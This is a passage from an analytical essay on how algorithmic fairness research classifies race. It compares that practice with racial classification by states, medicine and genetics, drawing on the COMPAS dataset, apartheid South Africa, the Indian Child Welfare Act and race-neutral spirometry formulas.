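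Mickel stresses that accuracy for Hispanic defendants also varied, from 61.8% to 64.7%. But the published rates are consistent with a test group of 102 Hispanic defendants, in which the highest and lowest rates would differ by three correct predictions. The results for Black defendants are more convincing because that group is much larger.

The experiment shows that researchers' choice of which labelled groups to include matters. Every model used the same labels from Broward County, so the experiment cannot show how much it matters who assigned them. To test Mickel's main claim, a researcher would need two independent records of the same defendants' race.

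Mickel's documentation form, CIRCSheets, includes questions about who decides a person's category and whether ethnicity takes priority over race. Mickel filled it in for COMPAS and recorded many of the answers as unclear. The form can therefore show researchers what information is missing, but only the people who create a dataset can supply it.

### What computer science adds

The social sciences and fairness research have simplified race in similar ways, but under different pressures.

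| | Social statistics | Algorithmic fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Usual record of race | A single measure | A single column, often from someone else's dataset |
| Typical use | Explaining an outcome, such as income | Defining the groups that a method compares |
| Pressure to simplify | Comparable surveys, regression, official categories | Comparable methods, one formula for any attribute |
| Main complaint of critics | Researchers treat race as a cause | Researchers treat groups as interchangeable |

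Social scientists also had professional reasons to prefer tidy categories. Hanna and colleagues quote a critic who observes that research ideally requires consistent variables and mutually exclusive categories, which multiracial people do not fit. The 1977 federal categories spread from government agencies to companies and schools, so researchers who used them could compare their results with many other sources. Regression also encouraged researchers to treat race as a fixed individual trait that they could hold constant.

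A regression can handle five racial categories almost as easily as two, by giving every category except one its own column of zeros and ones. Social scientists therefore had less technical reason to merge groups than someone using an algorithm that accepts only two. They also usually chose race because they wanted to study it, and they had no equivalent of the fairness paper that could use any column with two values.

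The comparison therefore weakens one part of Abdu and colleagues' argument and strengthens another. Quantitative researchers have long treated race as a fixed trait and left their categories unexplained, so performance and generalisability are not needed to explain these habits. Reducing race to two groups to suit an algorithm, and using it as a stand-in for any other attribute, are more distinctive of computer science.

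Watson-Daniels (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Color-blind Racism*, suggests a different source for the second habit. The paper draws on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who describes a way of talking about race in the United States that appeals to abstract equal treatment and leaves out the history of exclusion. A formula that treats all groups alike fits this description well. If the wider culture is responsible, social scientists should show the same tendency, and to some extent they do. Kohler-Hausmann cites research by John Levi Martin and King-To Yeung, who found that many social scientists say race is socially constructed but do not reflect this in their methods. Culture is a plausible explanation for the abstraction, but it does not explain why a method would accept two groups and not five.

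Martin and Yeung's finding also suggests that fairness researchers could cite Hanna and colleagues and still run the same experiments as before. Social scientists have had decades to absorb the critique, yet Kaufman (2025) argues in *The Race Variable* that common statistical adjustments still misrepresent racial inequality.

Better measurement alone would probably not change what fairness researchers do. If Broward County added a second column to the COMPAS data with each defendant's own account of their race, a sociologist could compare the two columns and learn something about how officers classify people. A computer scientist who needed a single score to compare with earlier papers would still have to choose one column and have a reason to keep only the Black and white defendants.

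## How the argument compares with studies of race in states, medicine and genetics

Governments, hospitals and genetics laboratories also have to decide which racial groups to record and who belongs to each. Scholars in science and technology studies, a field that examines how institutions and scientific knowledge shape each other, have long studied this classification as work that institutions do and asked how it affects the people being sorted. Their cases help show whether the values of computer science are unusual or whether every institution adapts racial categories to its own needs.

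### One man, five classifications

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) examine apartheid South Africa as an extreme case of racial classification. The Population Registration Act of 1950 required officials to assign everyone a race, which determined where people could live and work. The main groups were European, Asiatic, "Coloured" (people of mixed race) and "native" or Bantu.

The law required a definite racial classification for each person, but officials had no clear test for assigning one. In borderline cases they judged a person's appearance and "general acceptance", meaning whether neighbours, employers and others treated the person as white. Some put a pencil in people's hair to see whether it stayed there. About 100,000 people applied to change their classification, and few succeeded.

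Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, had a Coloured father and a white mother. Officials first recorded him as white, then as Coloured after apartheid began. They reclassified him twice more as he moved house and married women of different races. Finally, they classified both him and his Asian wife as Coloured so that the family could live together. He had crossed the official racial lines five times by the age of fifty.

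Bowker and Star distinguish Aristotelian categories, which have exact criteria that a person either meets or doesn't, from prototypical categories, which depend on how closely someone resembles a typical member. Apartheid's designers wanted Aristotelian categories, but officials mostly used prototypical ones, and Bowker and Star argue that being able to switch between the two gave officials great power.

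Fairness datasets similarly combine exact categories with judgments of resemblance. The race column gives each person one exact value, but the police officer or annotator who supplied it may have judged by resemblance. This would explain why the labels in Khan and Fu's face datasets matched for typical faces and differed for borderline ones.

### Categories that change people

Classification can also change how people understand themselves. The philosopher Ian Hacking calls this the "looping effect" in *Making Up People*, a 2006 essay in the London Review of Books. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Their first patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average patient had 17. Psychiatrists added the new symptoms to the diagnosis, and therapists encouraged patients to reveal more personalities.

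Hacking claims that in 1955 people did not experience themselves as "multiples" or deal with their families and employers as such, but in 1985 some did. This claim does not depend on whether the condition was real.

There is some evidence that official racial categories have a comparable effect. *How States Make Race* (Bailey, Fialho and Loveman, 2018) compares large Brazilian surveys from 1995 and 2008, before and well after the government adopted policies aimed at particular racial groups. In the later survey, more people described themselves in the state's terms. The paper concludes that the Brazilian state was making race, but "not from scratch" and not entirely as it intended. Other changes in Brazil over those 13 years could also have contributed to the shift.

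A fairness paper seems less likely to affect people in this way. A defendant in Broward County does not know that a researcher has relabelled him "non-Black", so he cannot respond to the label.

But a dataset can produce a different kind of loop. In *Genetic ancestry and the colonial legacies of race in genomics*, Amade M'Charek describes how geneticists group people along existing social and geographical borders, then treat the resulting diversity as a discovery. Fairness researchers could do the same with COMPAS. If they keep only Black and white defendants and publish the gap between them, later researchers can cite that gap as a reason to compare the same two groups.

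### How officials decided which children were Indian

Abdu and colleagues take their account of how states classify people from the sociologist Hana Brown. In a 2020 article, Brown studied the US Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978. According to The Society Pages, between 25% and 35% of American Indian children had been forcibly taken from their homes since 1900. The Act gives Native families and tribes special protections, and it defines an Indian child by citizenship. The child must be enrolled in a tribe, or be eligible for enrolment and have an enrolled biological parent.

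Officials often applied a racial test instead. The legal scholar Bethany Berger explains in a 2021 Jotwell review of Brown's article that caseworkers and judges used different racial tests, and that racial ideology did not account for the difference. Brown traced it to the standard of evidence, the records officials had to keep, and the incentives they faced in each institution.

| | Caseworkers | State court judges |
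|---|---|---|
| Standard of evidence | Quick personal judgement | Reasons based on statutes and precedent |
| Records | Often none, or a yes-or-no answer | Public written decisions |
| Incentives | Avoid extra paperwork; states receive federal money for adoptions | Keep authority over cases, or transfer them to reduce the workload |
| Racial test | Whether the child looked Indian | Whether the family lived as the judge thought Indians should |

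The caseworkers' test missed many children. A commission in Maine found that officials had misclassified half of the children the Act should have covered. The evidence on judges is less representative, because Brown's method yielded mostly cases from states whose courts had adopted the cultural test. Federal judges, who do not implement the Act and face less outside pressure, relied more openly on ideology.

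Abdu and colleagues describe the same three influences in fairness research. Under the field's standards of evidence, reviewers accept results without asking where the racial categories came from. Conferences do not require researchers to record how they treated multiracial people. Researchers have incentives to publish significant results, and companies have incentives to show that they comply with the law or to get a product approved. Abdu and colleagues add that companies keep much of their data private, which limits what outsiders can check.

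Brown's findings suggest an explanation other than disciplinary values. Caseworkers used appearance to judge citizenship because it was quick and nobody asked them to justify it, and they did not need to value it as a test. Fairness researchers may likewise reduce race to two groups because reviewers allow it, even if the researchers care a great deal about context. Values and institutions are hard to separate, since reviewers' standards partly express what a field values. But the distinction matters for reform, because a conference can change its submission form more easily than its members' values.

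### Mixed-race categories in the United States and Mexico

States have also used racial categories to pursue political goals. Abdu and colleagues illustrate this with the history of mixed-race people in two countries, drawing on work by Cedric Essi and David Dalton.

The United States once followed the one-drop rule, but its 2000 census let people choose several races. Many Americans celebrated multiracial people as proof that the country was leaving its racial divisions behind. In this account, people came to associate multiracial identity with the future and the national "melting pot", which made Black identity politics seem dated. Multiracial people also gained status partly through their distance from Blackness.

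The account of Mexico begins after the revolution, when a largely Indigenous middle class was gaining social and economic power. The government promoted a mixed, or mestizo, identity that fitted its plans for industrial development, rather than responding to this class's interests as an Indigenous group. People could stop being Indigenous and become mestizo by adopting modern technology and assimilating.

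South Africa handled mixed ancestry differently again. Its reclassification board at first refused to consider descent. Bowker and Star suggest this was because nearly all white South Africans had some traceable Black ancestry, so a one-drop rule would have threatened the group that apartheid was meant to protect.

Abdu and colleagues conclude from the American and Mexican cases that a category that seems inclusive can reinforce a racial hierarchy. This complicates the obvious remedy for fairness papers that omit multiracial people, which is to add a category for them. If a bank treats multiracial applicants better than Black ones, a separate multiracial category could reveal discrimination or hide it, depending on how the bank's staff or software perceive the multiracial applicants.

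The historical comparison is weaker on motive. The mestizo category served a national programme of the Mexican government. Fairness researchers who leave out multiracial people mostly seem to inherit the omission from their data, and the 60 papers contain no evidence that anyone left them out to protect a hierarchy. Abdu and colleagues warn only that researchers or companies could exploit the same freedom.

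### Whether fairness research makes race

Abdu and colleagues go further and propose that the algorithmic fairness community is "an emerging race-making institution". Race-making means creating and enforcing racial categories, and the evidence that the community creates them differs from the evidence that it enforces them.

Fairness researchers mostly rearrange labels that governments created, as when they drop four of the six labels in COMPAS. But they also create some categories. No US census form has a "non-Black" box, for example, and the use of skin type in place of race spread from one fairness paper to another.

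Some computer scientists also assign races to people, which is closer to what South African officials did. Annotators sort photographs by race, and Girrbach's team used a classifier to label nearly 200 million images of people. However, the people in those images do not receive identity cards or lose their homes because of the labels.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the claim. A racial category in a fairness paper affects people only if someone uses it to make decisions about them. A lender could do this by adopting a method that sets a separate cut-off score for each group, because an applicant's recorded race would then help determine whether they received a loan. Regulators could also copy the field's categories into their audit rules, though New York City instead took the categories for its audits of hiring tools from federal workforce reports.

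Abdu and colleagues base their argument partly on *Indigenous Statistics*, in which Maggie Walter and Chris Andersen argue that official statistics help to create racial categories and that this is an exercise of power. National statistics influence budgets and laws, whereas most experiments on the COMPAS dataset influence other experiments rather than policy. The word "emerging" is important here because algorithmic fairness research has the means to create racial categories, but so far there is much better evidence that it reproduces them than that it enforces them.

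### Why geneticists borrowed census categories

Medicine and genetics make a closer comparison, because scientists in these fields also want results that others can use. *The standardization of race and ethnicity in biomedical science editorials* (Smart, Tutton and colleagues, 2008) draws on 11 editorials and related guidelines from leading biomedical journals, and on interviews with 17 genetic scientists in the United Kingdom. The journals' advice varied, and over time it seemed to shift from defining race and ethnicity to prescribing how researchers should classify people. Most of the scientists said that, for practical reasons, they had taken their categories from government sources such as the UK census.

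*Racial Categories in Medicine* (Ellison, Smart and colleagues, 2007) describes researchers' reasons for choosing particular racial categories. Some thought that official categories improved the "portability" of findings between laboratories, clinics and policy makers. Others wanted categories that would not cause offence. Many knew that the categories were crude markers of both genes and social conditions.

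Scientists who wanted portable findings kept to official racial categories, because a medical finding about asthma in "Black Caribbean" patients is useful elsewhere only if other researchers use the same label. Portability is close to what Abdu and colleagues call generalisability, which has the opposite effect in fairness research. A fairness method is easier to reuse if it names no groups, so its designers make race abstract. The effect of generalisability on racial categories therefore depends on whether a field mainly produces methods or findings about particular groups.

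Funding rules gave medical researchers another reason to use the state's racial categories. Braun, Fausto-Sterling and colleagues (2007) point out in *Racial Categories in Medical Practice* that researchers had to describe their study populations to grant agencies in official racial terms. After recruiting people by these categories, they found it almost natural to analyse them the same way. Fairness researchers who download an existing dataset have no such obligation, which may help explain why none of the papers in Abdu's sample used the exact census schema.

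The official categories also include mixed-race people. *Race, Ethnicity, and Pharmacogenomic Variation* compares two large health databases, the American *All of Us* and the UK Biobank. *All of Us* lets participants choose more than one group, and 3.6% are recorded under "More than one". The UK Biobank requires a single choice but offers "Mixed" as an option, which 0.6% of participants chose.

Medical researchers also drop small groups, even though they don't need to rank fairness methods. *Vitamin D and socioeconomic deprivation mediate COVID-19 ethnic health disparities* used only Asian, Black and White participants, the three largest of the UK Biobank's six groups, and left out Chinese, Mixed and Other participants. Most fairness researchers who used COMPAS kept just two groups.

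### Eight ways to label a population

Biomedical researchers are not much better than algorithmic fairness researchers at explaining their racial categories. Lee (2009), in *"Race" and "ethnicity" in biomedical research*, examined how researchers constructed race and ethnicity in 204 grant-supported journal articles and what they concluded about health. Abdu and colleagues cite it as evidence that scientists often fail to explain or justify how they measure race. *Description of color/race in Brazilian biomedical research* found that only 13.5% of the articles it covered described participants' race, and that few studies defined their criteria.

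Geneticists also label populations inconsistently. In *Ambiguity and Scientific Authority*, Panofsky and Bliss (2017) tested whether geneticists were gaining authority over human difference by increasingly using US racial categories. They analysed articles that *Nature Genetics* published in 1993, 2001 and 2009, and interviewed geneticists about how they label populations. They found eight classification systems, some based on race, some on geography and some on ethnicity.

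Panofsky and Bliss argue that ambiguous labels supported geneticists' authority by helping them work with collaborators who wanted different categories. A label such as "European" can satisfy a researcher interested in migration, a doctor who wants to know a patient's race and a funder who expects an official category, as long as nobody asks exactly what it means.

More recent work suggests that the ambiguity now affects the word "ancestry". *Ancestry*, a review of how researchers use the term, found that continental labels such as "African" were the most common, and that many articles mixed several types of label. More than a quarter of the articles did not specify whether ancestry had been determined from genetic data or in some other way. In *Underrepresented populations in genomic research*, an interview study, genomic researchers generally preferred "ancestry" to "race", but some used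 race, ethnicity and ancestry together to capture the complexity of a person's origins.

The term "sensitive attribute" may have a similar effect in fairness research. A lawyer can read it as a protected class, a sociologist as a disadvantaged group and a privacy researcher as confidential information, so all three can use the same formula without agreeing on what race is. Vagueness would have this benefit in any interdisciplinary field, whether or not the field values performance.

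### Whether reporting rules work

If researchers gain from leaving their categories vague, asking them to be clearer may not achieve much. Abdu and colleagues propose that researchers always justify a racial schema by its relevance to the context under study, whatever other reasons they have. Readers could then judge where the results apply and whose interests the categories serve. Under this proposal, two papers could use different categories without either being wrong, because different groups matter in different places.

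Medical journals had already tried something similar. By 2007, according to Ellison and colleagues, 648 journals had signed up to guidelines under which authors who use race or ethnicity should explain how they measured them and "justify their relevance". But even detailed guidelines had little effect on published articles, and many editors would not impose rules without their scientific community's support.

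Ellison and colleagues also opposed a single set of categories for every setting, for much the same reason as Abdu's team. They thought racial categories could describe inequalities, such as who receives a transplant, but should not stand in for the causes. For example, some genes that affect whether a transplant succeeds vary in frequency between racial groups, but they cannot explain why some groups have less access to organs. To explain that, researchers would have to study the supply of suitable organs and the policies that give priority to well-matched patients over those in greatest need.

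The US National Academies made a stronger recommendation in their March 2023 report, *Using Population Descriptors in Genetics and Genomics Research*. *Guidance on use of race, ethnicity, and geographic origin* summarises the report's argument. Human genetic variation is mostly continuous, so geneticists who use race, ethnicity or geographic origin as a substitute for genetic ancestry put the validity of their work at risk. Such labels can also encourage people to think of human groups as distinct types.

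At least one major project has followed the advice. *HPRC2*, which presents a new reference collection of human genomes, uses labels such as "European-like" to indicate genetic similarity to a set of earlier samples, not a person's identity. It combines small groups into larger ones only when a scientific question requires it, and publishes how the two sets of labels correspond.

One project cannot show how widely geneticists have adopted the recommendations. *Incorporating polygenic risk scores and social determinants of health across populations* describes genetics as moving away from racial and ethnic labels that remain common in health research, but this is a general judgement rather than a count.

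Fairness researchers could not copy the National Academies' solution. A geneticist can measure genes directly instead of using race as a substitute, but someone who studies racial discrimination needs a record of race because race is the subject. Fairness researchers could more easily adopt the practice of publishing how labels were matched. For example, a researcher who merged the COMPAS labels could publish a table showing which original groups went into each new one.

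The proposal for contextual justification has two practical weaknesses. Researchers could satisfy it by repeating a stock sentence in every paper about the importance of Black and white people in American history. It can also make methods harder to compare, since a schema chosen for a Florida court may not match the one used in earlier experiments.

A more specific rule would be harder to satisfy with a stock sentence. A conference could ask who recorded race, which groups the researcher dropped or merged, and why the remaining groups matter where the system operates. A researcher using COMPAS would then have to explain why the Hispanic defendants are missing. To keep results comparable, researchers could still report the usual Black–white comparison alongside a fuller one.

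Brown's study suggests that such a rule would also need consequences for breaking it. San Francisco introduced monthly checks, and caseworkers who had failed to identify a Native child at first had to do extra paperwork. Berger does not report how many more children the checks identified, but they at least made being careless more work than being careful. A conference could do something similar by having reviewers return papers that leave their racial categories unexplained.

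### Race in a breathing test

A recent change in lung medicine shows why context matters more than a general preference for or against racial categories. In spirometry, a breathing test, a patient blows into a machine that measures how much air comes out in the first second. Doctors compare this volume with a formula's prediction for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height.

Many formulas have also used race. A widely used version from 2012 had separate predictions for White, Black, Northeast Asian and Southeast Asian people. It gave anyone outside these groups, including people of mixed origin, the average of the four predictions. In 2022, researchers produced GLI-Global, a single formula for everyone that weights the four groups equally. American and European lung societies now recommend it.

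Removing race did not remove assumptions about race, as Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, demonstrate. Black Americans have a lower average lung volume than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. Some of this gap may come from pollution, dangerous work and other harmful conditions, in which case doctors should not treat it as normal. The researchers calculated how much of the gap the new formula implicitly attributes to such conditions:

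implied share = (new prediction − old prediction for the group) / (old prediction for white people − old prediction for the group).

Suppose the old formula predicts 3.0 litres for a Black woman and 3.5 litres for a similar white woman, and the new one predicts 3.31 litres for both. The implied share is 0.31 / 0.5, or 62%. Adibi and Sadatsafavi obtained this figure for Black adults in US survey data, and 39% for Asian adults. An earlier study led by Adibi had estimated the true shares at about 26% and 7%. The new formula therefore seems to overcorrect, because its designers weighted four groups equally instead of choosing weights to match evidence about living conditions.

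The racial schema limited this analysis too. The 2012 formula placed Hispanic people in the White category, so the researchers had no gap to calculate for the 2,564 Hispanic adults in their data.

If the Black woman in the example breathes out 2.5 litres, she reaches 83% of the old formula's prediction but only 76% of the new one's. The lower figure could help her get a diagnosis and treatment, but it could also count against her if she applied to become a firefighter. In 1978, US regulators required a racial adjustment for cotton workers to prevent employers from rejecting Black applicants in this way.

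This conflict can be described with two fairness criteria. Independence requires scores to have the same distribution in every racial group, much as demographic parity does for yes-or-no decisions. Sufficiency requires people with the same score to face the same risk of a bad outcome, whatever their race. The old formula satisfied independence, which is useful for employment. Adibi and Sadatsafavi conclude that the new formula satisfies sufficiency, which suits clinical care. The impossibility theorem shows that, except in special cases, no score can satisfy all the main fairness criteria at once.

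Research on lung function in medicine also shows that a formula can predict death well while defining healthy lungs badly. Some researchers had defended race-neutral formulas because they predicted illness and death about as well as the old ones. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this reasoning with a deliberately bad formula that predicts the same healthy lung volume for everybody. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the old formula scored 0.604 for predicting deaths within ten years, the new one 0.640 and the bad one 0.787. The bad formula probably did best because it ignores age, which gives worse scores to older people, who are more likely to die.

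### How little the two fields read each other

Fairness researchers could have learned from these debates, and doctors could have used the impossibility theorem. Adibi and Sadatsafavi measured how often fairness research cites medicine by collecting the references in all 515 full papers from FAccT between 2022 and 2024. Of 39,203 citations, 519 (1.32%) were to articles in the 500 leading medical journals. These citations were spread across 454 articles, none of which was cited more than five times. Several of the most cited journals specialise in digital health, which suggests that fairness researchers mostly read the part of medicine closest to computing.

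They also examined seven documents in which medical societies reconsidered race in clinical formulas. None cited a paper from FAccT or a major machine learning conference, and none used the field's terms for fairness.

The second result is more informative, because all seven documents were about race in algorithms. The 1.32% is harder to interpret without a figure for other disciplines, since many FAccT papers have nothing to do with health. The count also excludes general journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, which publish some medical research. Even so, fairness researchers and doctors share so little reading that they are unlikely to have copied their habits directly from each other. Where both leave racial categories unexplained, a common cause is more plausible, such as dependence on government data or reviewers who do not ask for an explanation.

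Patients rarely took part in the medical debate. Adibi and colleagues surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries and found that 75% were comfortable with clinical calculators using race or ethnicity as an input. The share rose to 88% if their doctor explained the reason. But between 22% and 43%, depending on the calculator, did not see themselves in the racial categories it offered.
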